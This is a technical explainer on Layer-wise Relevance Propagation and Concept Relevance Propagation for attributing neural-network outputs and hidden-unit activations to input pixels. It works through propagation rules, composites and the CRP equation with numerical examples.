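# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Concept Relevance Propagation for visualising neurons and channels

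## Neurons, channels and the question of what drives them

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes a number that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "dog" on a photograph, and divides it among the photograph's pixels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends LRP by restricting the division to chosen components inside the network, so that a single component gets its own map. Researchers developed both methods mainly on image classifiers, but the same arithmetic works on text, heart recordings and other data.

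Such methods are needed because training, rather than an engineer, determines what each internal component of a neural network responds to. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets the numerical weights, often many millions of them. Nobody records what the components come to respond to, so someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog", or whether the label depended on the dog or on the lawn behind it, has to work it out from the trained network.

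### The parts of an image classifier

A small network that sorts greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels into shoes and shirts is built from neurons, short calculations that each produce one number. A neuron in the first layer takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each brightness value by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. Its activation is this total, or zero if the total is negative. One such neuron might have weights of −1 in the left column of the patch, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, with a constant of zero. A patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right then gives an activation of 3. An evenly grey patch gives 0. A patch that is white on the left and black on the right gives a total of −3, so the activation is 0. This neuron therefore responds to vertical edges only when the bright side is on the right.

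The network applies the same nine weights, called a filter, to every 3-by-3 patch of the picture. A 28-by-28 picture has 26 times 26 such patches, so one filter produces a grid of 676 neurons, called a channel. A first layer with eight filters has eight channels and 5,408 neurons. The second layer works the same way, except that each neuron takes its input from a 3-by-3 patch across all eight channels, and so combines edges into corners or curves. After a few such convolutional layers, a final layer has one neuron per class, and the network chooses shoe or shirt according to which of the two neurons has the larger activation.

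Each neuron also has a receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect its activation. In the example this is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, and it grows with every further layer until it covers the whole picture. The receptive field limits the size of the pattern a neuron can respond to, but the pattern may be much smaller.

All the neurons of a channel share their weights, so they measure the same pattern at different places, and most researchers therefore study the channel as a whole. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CRP, does this and simplifies further by assuming that each channel stands for exactly one thing. This assumption is not built into the architecture as the shared weights are, and the paper notes that several filters may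 well encode something together. Here, "unit" means any component whose activation one can read off, such as a single neuron, a channel or a direction in a layer (a weighted mixture of its neurons).

For the edge filter, nine weights were enough to tell what drives it. This stops working a few layers up. A channel in the tenth layer has weights for hundreds of channels in the ninth, and these are uninterpretable without already knowing what the ninth-layer channels respond to, so people look at inputs instead of weights.

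### Three ways to show what a unit responds to

One option, called activation maximisation, is to synthesise an image x that makes the unit's activation z(x) as large as possible. The procedure starts from noise, calculates for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Without constraints, the search tends to end in an adversarial image, which activates the unit very strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Much of the research has therefore gone into constraints that keep the result natural, such as a penalty on fine-grained noise. These constraints help only to a degree. Achtibat and colleagues cite user studies in which people found synthetic images more abstract and harder to interpret than real ones.

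A single synthesised image also has to represent everything a unit responds to. A unit that responds to apples may respond to green, red and halved ones, and the image either blends these confusingly or shows only one. Because the image matches no actual input, it doesn't show whether the unit contributed to the classification of a particular photograph.

The second option is to run a whole dataset through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation and look at the top eight or twelve. These reference examples are real photographs rather than synthesised images, and a viewer can often guess their common theme. But if the top images all show a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird, the branch, a horizontal brown stripe or the blurred green background, and the ranking does not separate them. Cropping each image to the receptive field of the most active neuron narrows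 the choice in early layers but helps little in late ones, where the field can cover most of the image. The top images also show only what activates the unit most strongly within that dataset. A high activation does not mean that later layers use it, so Achtibat and colleagues propose ranking images by relevance instead, which they call relevance maximisation (RelMax).

Lastly, one can hold the input fixed and ask which parts of it were responsible for the unit's activation. This gives a map with one score per pixel, usually drawn as a heatmap. A channel's activations already form a grid, so enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph and laying it on top gives such a map with little computation. The result is blurry, however, and the method fails for units without a position in the image, such as the neurons of a final layer. Covering the photograph patch by patch and recording how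 the activation changes works for any unit, but requires running the network again for every patch. LRP and CRP instead trace the activation back through the layers to the pixels, in roughly the time of one backward pass.

Unlike the other two displays, a map of this kind shows what happened on this input. It does not show what happens on other inputs, and it gives a location but no description. CRP was developed to supply that description.

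### Where in the input, and what feature

Achtibat and colleagues open their paper with three photographs of faces. Their classifier is a VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network with sixteen layers of weights, trained further on Adience, a collection of face photographs with age labels. The network predicted the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+ for the three faces. An ordinary heatmap for each prediction marks the eye region.

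When the network predicts age, the heatmaps highlight much the same region around the eyes for all three faces, but the most relevant channels relate to different features. For the child, the reference examples for these channels show large irises and round eyes. For the young adult, the channels relate to the visible white of the eye (the sclera) and more apparent eyebrows. For the oldest face, they relate to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids, pronounced tear sacs and, outside the eye region, a large knobby nose. A reader with only the heatmaps would probably conclude that the network tells age by the eyes, and might imagine a single feature, such as wrinkles, that is absent in the child and strong in the old person.

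A heatmap loses this information because each pixel's score is a sum over everything the network did with that pixel. If a pixel beside the eye contributes 3 through a wrinkle channel and 2 through an iris channel, the heatmap shows 5, and it would show the same if the two values were swapped. If the contributions are 3 and −3, the heatmap shows 0, as it would for a patch of empty wall.

The problem extends beyond faces. Achtibat and colleagues found that heatmaps for a classifier of bird species almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever species the network predicted, so they don't indicate whether the beak, the eye or the colour of the plumage made the difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that, more generally, methods that score inputs indicate which parts of an input matter for a prediction,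 but not how the network represents those parts or uses them across its layers.

The age example does not prove that the network judges old age by eyelids. It consists of three chosen faces, and the classifier puts only 51.0 percent of the test faces in the right age group. People supplied the descriptions ("round eyes", "wrinkles") after looking at reference examples. The example also includes no intervention, such as switching off the wrinkle channel to see whether the predicted age falls. The narrower claim that near-identical heatmaps can go with quite different channels seems safe, because these limitations don't affect it.

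Researchers often call an explanation of one prediction "local" and an account of what a unit responds to in general "global". Heatmaps are local and show where the relevant regions of an image are. Synthesised images and reference examples are global and partly show what a unit responds to. Achtibat and colleagues call their combination of the two "glocal". They rank the channels by relevance for one prediction, show reference examples for the top few, and use a map for each channel to mark the relevant part of each image.

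### What "concept" means in this literature

The word "concept" in CRP's name suggests more than the method calculates, and the literature uses it in more than one sense. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, define concepts as semantically meaningful parts of an image. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) treats them as units of explanation that people can, by definition, understand. Achtibat and colleagues borrow an older definition from educational research, in which a concept is an abstraction that a person forms by generalising from particulars. In their example, the viewer does the abstracting, and might extract roundness from pictures of a clock and a ball.

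One of the paper's running examples is a "fur" concept that contributes to the prediction "dog". To compute this contribution, the program receives the name of a layer and the number 274, which is the index of a channel in a late layer of a VGG-16. The word "fur" comes from people who looked at a dozen image segments for channel 274 and saw fur. If they had written "animal texture" or "fine parallel lines", every number in the relevance map would be the same. The paper describes words like "fur" as stand-ins for the identifiers of network elements and warns that "assigning meaning to individual units is often subjective".

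Other methods tie a concept's name to a measurement. Network Dissection (2017) takes images in which people have outlined and labelled every object and texture, and measures how well a channel's activation overlaps with each label. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) takes a set of images collected for a concept, such as stripes, and trains a simple classifier to find the matching direction inside the network. Both methods start with a concept and can fail to find it in the network. CRP starts with a unit and leaves the naming until the end. With this approach, nobody needs to guess in advance what the network has learned or pay for labels, but nothing in the procedure can reject a bad name.

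A unit may also have no good name. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations inside networks may have no faithful description in human language. Achtibat and colleagues similarly concede that a network is not guaranteed to divide up the world as people would. So when a paper reports that the "red spot" channel drove a prediction, only the channel's share of the relevance is a result of the calculation. The claim that the channel encodes red spots is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even where the map is right.

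### From explaining outputs to explaining hidden units

Researchers were trying to examine individual units before LRP existed. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to Zeiler and Fergus, who visualised the filters of AlexNet in 2014 and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones.

LRP was developed for a different purpose, to explain classifiers' decisions. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which appeared in the journal *PLoS ONE* in July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues argued that a bare yes or no is of limited value to an expert who has to check a classification and needs to know where in the image the evidence lies. Their method expresses a classifier's output as a sum of scores, one per pixel. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as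 evidence against it. They applied the method to neural networks and to an older family of image classifiers that contain no neurons.

LRP has always computed scores for hidden units, because it must pass through every layer to reach the pixels. Bach and colleagues explain the idea on a toy network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. LRP distributes the output's score to the hidden neurons and then from them to the inputs, keeping the total the same at each stage. The hidden scores served only to compute the input scores. In 2017 *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classification, where every intermediate layer also receives relevance values but the aim is still to score each part of the input.

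Achtibat and colleagues report that researchers mostly disregarded these hidden scores as a "by-product". A few groups did use them, but only as raw numbers, for example to decide which parts of a network to prune or to detect classifiers that relied on accidental features of their training images. Others neglected the scores because knowing that channel 274 received a ninth of the relevance, for example, is of little interest without knowing what that channel responds to.

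Parts of the remedy already existed. Achtibat and colleagues credit the paper on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which gave LRP a mathematical foundation, with the first outline of how to explain a network's internal sub-processes on a single input. They also mention an informal demonstration by Chris Olah and colleagues, which combined synthesised images of units with maps of where those units mattered, using a cruder attribution method. CRP built on LRP to combine such ideas. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, together with RelMax and an open-source program for computing both.

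## How LRP divides an output among the inputs

LRP works backwards from the output to the pixels. At each neuron, it splits that neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. CRP uses the same arithmetic, so the choices described here affect maps of single channels as much as maps of whole predictions.

### The basic rule

Take a neuron j that receives input from several neurons in the layer below. Input neuron i has activation aᵢ, and the connection from i to j has weight wᵢⱼ, so i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The contributions add up to the total zⱼ. The neuron then sets a negative total to zero, a step called ReLU. If j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule (LRP-0 or LRP-z in the literature) gives i the share

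R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input that supplied a quarter of a neuron's total gets a quarter of that neuron's relevance. Neuron i usually feeds many neurons j in the next layer, and its relevance Rᵢ is the sum of the shares it gets from them.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the standard procedure, in which relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, so ReLU needs no rule of its own. A neuron with a negative total outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and has no relevance to pass on.

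The rule conserves relevance. Neuron j passes on the sum of (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ over all its inputs i. The contributions zᵢⱼ add up to zⱼ, so the fractions add up to 1 and the sum is Rⱼ. Since every neuron passes on exactly what it received, every layer has the same total relevance. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output that LRP started from. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) lists this property as the method's first proposition.

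Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), and output y = h₁ + 2h₂. For the input x = (1, 2), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1 and y is 6. h₁ contributes 4 to the output and h₂ contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so their relevances are 4 and 2.

In the first layer, h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 4 splits evenly, with 2 going to each input. h₂ received 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, for a total of 1. The basic rule multiplies its relevance of 2 by 3/1 and by −2/1, which gives 6 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. Altogether, x₁ gets 2 + 6 = 8 and x₂ gets 2 − 4 = −2. These scores sum to the output of 6, as conservation requires, although x₁'s score is larger than the output.

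A neuron's total zⱼ also includes a constant, its bias bⱼ, so the inputs' contributions add up to only zⱼ − bⱼ, and the fraction bⱼ / zⱼ of the relevance does not reach any input. If h₂ in the example had a bias of 1, h₂ would be 2 and y would be 8. The basic rule would still give the inputs 8 and −2, and the remaining 2 would stay with the bias. Counting the bias as an extra input with a constant activation of 1 formally restores conservation, but those 2 units still don't appear on the map. Leaving the bias out of the denominator divides all 8 units between the inputs, which then get 14 and −6. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) compares several rules on VGG-16 and finds that they leave different shares of the output to the biases.

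### Gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same relevances as a simpler calculation, multiplying the gradient by the input entry by entry. At x = (1, 2) both hidden neurons are active, so the ReLUs have no effect and y = (2x₁ + x₂) + 2(3x₁ − x₂) = 8x₁ − x₂. The gradient, which measures how fast y changes with each input, is (8, −1). Multiplying it by the input gives (8, −2), the same relevances as above.

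The result in the example holds more generally. Suppose every neuron j in some layer has relevance aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. For an active neuron aⱼ equals zⱼ, so the basic rule gives neuron i in the layer below the sum over active j of (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ. The zⱼ cancel, leaving aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ, and that sum is the gradient with respect to aᵢ. The same form therefore holds one layer down, and repeating the step extends it to the pixels. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace the observation to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, and Gibaru and Nyiri extend it to networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations.

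A gradient entry of −1 for x₂ means that raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers y by 0.1, whereas the relevance of −2 is x₂'s contribution to the whole output. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) therefore separate sensitivity methods from attribution methods in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They class LRP and gradient times input as attribution methods with an implicit baseline, meaning that the method, rather than the user, determines what the input is compared with. Gradient times input compares the input with zero.

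With only the basic rule, LRP would offer little beyond the gradient for such networks. In practice, its other rules distinguish it, and most of them exist because the basic rule works poorly in deep networks.

### Small denominators

The problem already appears in h₂. Its two contributions, 3 and −2, nearly cancel, so the rule divides by a small total and turns a relevance of 2 into shares of 6 and −4. Raising x₂ to 2.99 makes this worse: h₂ falls to 0.01 and its relevance to 0.02, but the inputs still get 6 and −5.98. When every layer uses the basic rule, a neuron's relevance shrinks along with its total, so the shares neither grow without limit nor shrink as the neuron gets close to switching off.

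When h₂ switches off, its contributions to the relevances vanish all at once. At x = (1, 2.99), the output is 5.01 and the relevances are 8 and −2.99. At x = (1, 3.01), the output is still 5.01, but h₂ is inactive and the relevances are 2 and 3.01. These nearly identical inputs have the same output but very different explanations, with x₂ changing from evidence against the output to evidence for it.

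A deep network has many neurons close to this threshold. Researchers call the resulting noise in the gradient "gradient shattering". *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect on VGG-16, where the basic rule produces a speckled map that would be hard to use for further analysis. Gibaru and Nyiri found that, on the same architecture, a random perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's map by 1.5 percent and the maps of the other rules they tested by 0.06 to 0.11 percent.

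The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the denominator rises from 4 to 5 for h₁ and from 1 to 2 for h₂. The constant absorbs a fifth of h₁'s relevance and half of h₂'s, so the neurons with the weakest totals lose the largest share. Conservation fails by the amount absorbed, 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. *Identifying individual facial expressions* mentions an optional step that rescales the scores before the next layer to keep their sum the same. In practice, people often choose an ε far below 1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left the epsilon rule out of their results because its scores were identical to the basic rule's, so a tiny ε evidently prevents division by zero but does little to reduce noise.

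The gamma rule strengthens the positive weights. In both the numerator and the denominator, it replaces each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺, where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₂ become 6 and −2, which sum to 4, and the relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. The denominator is now further from zero, and the rule still conserves relevance. A programming tutorial from TU Berlin treats the basic, epsilon and gamma rules as one formula with different settings, which is also the usual way to implement them.

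As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less and less. In the limit they disappear, which gives the positive-only rule, also known as z⁺:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ⁺ / (sum of all positive contributions to j) · Rⱼ

Here x₁ gets all of h₂'s relevance and x₂ gets none. Every fraction lies between 0 and 1, so no share can exceed the relevance being divided. However, the map can no longer show evidence against a class. In the example, x₂ lowered h₂, yet its score is positive. The rule also assumes that activations are never negative. Gibaru and Nyiri found that it loses part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

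The alpha-beta rule is a compromise that treats positive and negative contributions separately, dividing α times the neuron's relevance among the positive ones and −β times it among the negative ones. Relevance is conserved if α − β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0 is the positive-only rule. (Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β.) With α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ gives 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The formula breaks down for h₁, which has no negative contributions to receive the −β share. If a program drops that share, the inputs receive 8 units of relevance from a neuron that had 4.

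No connection can multiply relevance by more than α or less than −β, whereas the basic rule has no such limit. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies such bounds. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

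### Rules for the lowest layers

Pixels need separate treatment because a pixel value of zero can still carry information. If black is 0, the basic rule gives every black pixel a relevance of zero, even when a neuron responds to the darkness. Recoding the image so that black is −1 would change the relevance map, even though the picture looks the same.

The flat rule avoids this by ignoring both activations and weights and giving each of a neuron's n inputs an equal share, Rⱼ / n. The map then shows which patches mattered but no detail within a patch. People apply the rule to the first layer or the first few layers, and applying it to more layers makes the map coarser.

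The input-layer rule for bounded pixels (the zᴮ-rule) keeps the weights and instead changes the point of comparison. If a pixel can take values from l to h, the rule measures each contribution from the value that would have been least favourable to the neuron. That is l for a positive weight and h for a negative one:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose both inputs in the example range from 0 to 4. For h₂, x₁ is 1 above its minimum and has weight 3, which counts as 3. Meanwhile x₂ is 2 below its maximum and has weight −1, which counts as 2, because a larger x₂ would have suppressed h₂ further. The relevance of 2 therefore splits into 1.2 and 0.8.

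The table applies each rule to the first layer of the example, with the basic rule in the layer above.

| Rule in the first layer | Shares from h₁ to x₁ and x₂ | Shares from h₂ to x₁ and x₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 and 2 | 6 and −4 | 8 and −2 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 3 and −2 | 4.6 and −0.4 | 4.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and −1 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
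| Positive-only | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Flat | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Bounded inputs, 0 to 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 3.2 and 2.8 | 6 |

Almost all the disagreement comes from h₂, the neuron whose contributions conflict.

### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. The basic and epsilon rules gave noisy maps in deep networks, while the positive-only and alpha-beta rules gave clean maps that hardly changed with the class being explained. So practitioners gradually moved to composites, which assign different rules to different layers. Networks with attention layers need further rules.

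Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual pattern for image classifiers, which is to apply the epsilon rule with a very small ε (or the basic rule) to the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule with α of 1 or 2 to the convolutional layers, and the flat or bounded-pixel rule to the first layer. This plausibly works because classes often share features and differ in which features count against them, and keeping the negative contributions near the output preserves those differences. Further down, there are many more layers in which noise can build up, and the alpha-beta rule limits it. Where to switch rules is also a choice, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests the epsilon rule both in the last three layers only and in all fully connected layers.

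Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied LRP to a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. The maps for "dog" and "cat" marked the same areas when a single rule was used throughout VGG-16, but each marked mainly the right animal when a composite was used.

They also measured the effect on roughly 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 (with CaffeNet) and on 50,000 from ImageNet (with VGG-16). They scored each map by the share of its positive relevance that fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects, weighted so that small objects count more. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. On PASCAL VOC, the four composites scored 2.48 to 2.72, the basic rule 2.13 and the positive-only rule 1.49. On ImageNet, the composites scored 1.70 to 1.90, the basic rule 1.35 and the positive-only rule 1.61.

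The paper concludes that composites clearly outperform the alternatives, but its ImageNet results only partly support this. Without the weighting for size, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in every layer put 70.6 percent of the positive relevance inside the box, and the positive-only rule put 69.9 percent. Three of the four composites scored lower than both. Most ImageNet photographs have one labelled object, often a large one, so a rule that ignores the class can still score well. The composites' advantage is more convincing on PASCAL VOC, where pictures often contain objects from several classes.

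The box is the right target for a map only if the network relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the class score more sharply. The test is therefore reasonable on average, but when a particular map puts relevance on the background, the test can't show whether the map is wrong or the network used the background.

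Composites are also used well beyond the networks in this test. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of convolutional networks in geoscience, cites them as recommended practice. But the best rule seems to depend on the network and the task. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), the researchers planted signals at known nodes of synthetic networks, so they knew which nodes should receive relevance. For signals with a clear structure, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked one of these nodes first and put about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on them, outperforming the alpha-beta and positive-only rules. No rule did well on a very sparse signal. The top-ranked node was correct only about 27 to 33 percent of the time, although the model was still around 80 percent accurate.

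### Deep Taylor Decomposition

The rules so far look like a collection of fixes. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues introduced Deep Taylor Decomposition as an attempt to derive them from a single principle.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value at that point plus its slope times the distance from it. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies this to one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and looks for a root point, a set of input values where the relevance would be zero. The actual relevance is then the sum of each input's share, which is the slope for that input times its distance from the root.

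In the example, the relevance of h₂ is 2h₂ = 6x₁ − 2x₂ as long as the neuron is active. This is zero wherever x₂ = 3x₁, so every point on that line is a candidate root. A root (r₁, r₂) gives 6(1 − r₁) to x₁ and −2(2 − r₂) to x₂. The root (0, 0) gives 6 and −4, as the basic rule does, and (0.5, 1.5) gives 3 and −1, as the gamma rule does. The positive-only rule corresponds to (2/3, 2), which differs from the input only in x₁, and the bounded-pixel rule to (0.8, 2.4). In each case, the two shares add up to 2.

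Rules can therefore be compared by their roots. A root near the input seems preferable to a distant one, since the approximation is local, and a root should consist of values that the inputs could take. The original proposal used the second criterion and recommended the positive-only rule for layers with non-negative inputs, which in a ReLU network means every layer except possibly the first. For that reason, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* treats Deep Taylor and the positive-only rule as giving identical results in ReLU networks.

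Sixt and Landgraf argue that the derivation does not provide the guarantees claimed for it. They say in part that the permitted input values narrow down the root without determining it, and that later advice on composites relies on loosely defined properties and on what the user finds understandable.

They then prove two results about the choice of root. If the root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the ordinary gradient times the distance from the root, so it has the same gradient noise that the method was supposed to avoid. If the root moves with the input, as it does for the gamma and positive-only rules, the relevances in lower layers also depend on how it moves. The theory doesn't limit this movement, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any map.

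A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear piece as the input. Another objection is that the rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons, and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. For each of the four rules they tested, some of the roots had a different gradient and so lay in a different piece. Some roots even had the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points couldn't explain the output.

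This experiment used a tiny, untrained network. Its counterexample is enough to refute the guarantee, as intended, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a trained classifier's maps are. The rules still conserve relevance, apart from the exceptions above. Without a derivation, they may still produce useful maps, but the case for a particular rule has to come from tests.

Researchers have since proposed other foundations. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the basic, positive-only and alpha-beta rules all solve one optimisation problem with conservation as a constraint, each for a different reference flow. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) derive gradients and the alpha-beta family from a two-player game on the network, where different equilibria yield different methods. Both approaches make the rules easier to compare, but the user still has to choose a reference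 flow or an equilibrium, much as they previously had to choose a root.

### Why conservation does not settle the division

Conservation alone cannot determine the relevance scores, because it is one equation and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. In the worked example, it requires only that the two scores add up to 6, so (8, −2), (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3) and (100, −94) all satisfy it. Requiring conservation at every neuron adds constraints, but a neuron with n inputs still has n − 1 free shares. The flat rule, for example, conserves relevance but ignores what the neuron computes.

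Further requirements could in principle narrow down the possible divisions. Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, are the only division that satisfies four particular axioms. Sixt and Landgraf point out that Deep Taylor Decomposition has no comparable result.

Implementation invariance is a proposed requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites an earlier counterexample showing that LRP in general violates it. The network in the worked example can be turned into another counterexample by inserting a layer with u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₂), then computing h₁ = ReLU(2u − v) and h₂ = ReLU(3u − 4v). For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness, both hidden neurons and the output keep the same values. The basic rule again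 gives 8 and −2. With the positive-only rule, however, u gets all 6 units because v's outgoing weights are all negative, and u passes them to x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2. The inputs therefore get 2 and 4, whereas they got 4 and 2 in the original network.

How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Someone studying hidden units wants an explanation that reflects how the network is built, so two networks with different layers may well need different explanations. But here the rearrangement reverses which input appears more important without changing the network's behaviour.

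Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that deciding which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to deciding which assumptions one prefers. They want studies to report those assumptions along with the map. For LRP, this would mean stating the rule for each layer, its parameters and the treatment of biases, since changing any of these can change the scores for the same network and photograph.

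## Starting the attribution at a hidden unit

Each step of LRP uses only a neuron's relevance and the contributions of its inputs, so the procedure can start at any value the network computes. To study a hidden unit, one can start at the unit and trace its activation back to the pixels, or start at a class output and follow only the relevance that passes through the unit. Achtibat and colleagues describe both as uses of CRP. The resulting maps often look alike, but the first shows how the pixels contribute to the unit's activation, while the second shows how they contribute to the class score through that unit.

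### Two maps of the same unit

A unit map attributes a unit's activation on a given input to the input's pixels. After running the network, the program sets the unit's relevance to its activation, sets every other relevance in that layer to zero, and applies the propagation rules from there down to the pixels. For a channel, each neuron's starting relevance is its own activation. The layers above don't affect the map, so it doesn't depend on any output class.

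In the worked network from the previous section, the input (1, 2) gives h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) an activation of 1. Inside the ReLU, x₁ adds 3 and x₂ subtracts 2, so with the basic rule the unit map of h₂ is (3, −2).

A class-conditional unit map explains the part of a class score that passed through the unit. The program propagates relevance from the output to the unit's layer, sets the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. For the output y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6, h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and h₂ receives 2. Setting h₁'s relevance to zero and propagating h₂'s gives the map (6, −4), which sums to 2, h₂'s contribution to y.

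Suppose the network also has a second output, y₂ = h₁ − h₂ = 3. For this output, h₂ has a relevance of −1 and a class-conditional map of (−3, 2). Heatmaps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue, so x₁ is red in the map for y and blue in the map for y₂. The input x₁ excites h₂ equally in both cases, but a more active h₂ lowers y₂, so through this unit x₁ counts against y₂ and x₂ counts in its favour. Reading red in a class-conditional map as "the unit responded here" is therefore wrong whenever the unit counts against the class.

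Neither map can show why a unit stayed inactive. At x = (1, 3.01), x₂ outweighs x₁, so h₂ is zero. With no activation or relevance to divide, both maps are blank, even though x₂ kept h₂ inactive.

The starting point and the propagation rule are separate choices. For example, Achtibat and colleagues start at a single neuron and apply the flat rule, which ignores weights and activations, in every layer below. Every pixel connected to the neuron then gets some relevance, so the map outlines the neuron's receptive field. For neurons near the edge of the image, the outline is rectangular rather than square, because part of the field lies in the padding the network adds around the image.

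### The CRP equation

Ordinary LRP starts from one selected output. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs, and to explain the digit 3, LRP starts with that output's score and sets the other nine to zero. Starting with all ten would add ten maps together, and a positive pixel would no longer be evidence for any particular digit. CRP extends this selection to hidden layers, an idea that Achtibat and colleagues trace to a brief remark in an earlier paper.

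They write θ for the set of selected outputs and units, which they call conditions, and θₗ for the conditions that apply to layer l. For a neuron j in layer l and one of its inputs i, the basic rule becomes

R(i←j | x, θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · [sum of δ(j, c) over all c in θₗ] · Rⱼ(x | θ)

The fraction zᵢⱼ / zⱼ is the same as in LRP, and Rⱼ(x | θ) is the relevance that reached j under the conditions in the layers above. The term in square brackets selects the neurons. δ(j, c) is 1 if j and c are the same neuron and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 if j is on the list for its layer and 0 if it isn't. For a layer without a list, the term is 1 for every neuron, so the layer works as in ordinary LRP. A program can multiply the layer's relevances by a mask of ones and zeros instead of computing the sum, and it can use any other propagation rule in place of the basic fraction.

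In a convolutional layer, a neuron has a position (p, q) as well as a channel number j. The equation becomes

R(i←(p,q,j) | x, θ ∪ θₗ) = (z(i,(p,q,j)) / z(p,q,j)) · [sum of δ(j, c) over all c in θₗ] · R(p,q,j)(x | θ)

The selection term now compares only channel numbers, so the mask either keeps a channel's relevance at every position or deletes all of it.

Achtibat and colleagues describe several conditions in one layer as a logical OR and conditions in different layers as a logical AND. Selecting both h₁ and h₂ keeps relevance that passes through either, which gives (8, −2), the ordinary map for y. Selecting y and h₂ keeps only relevance that starts at y and passes through h₂.

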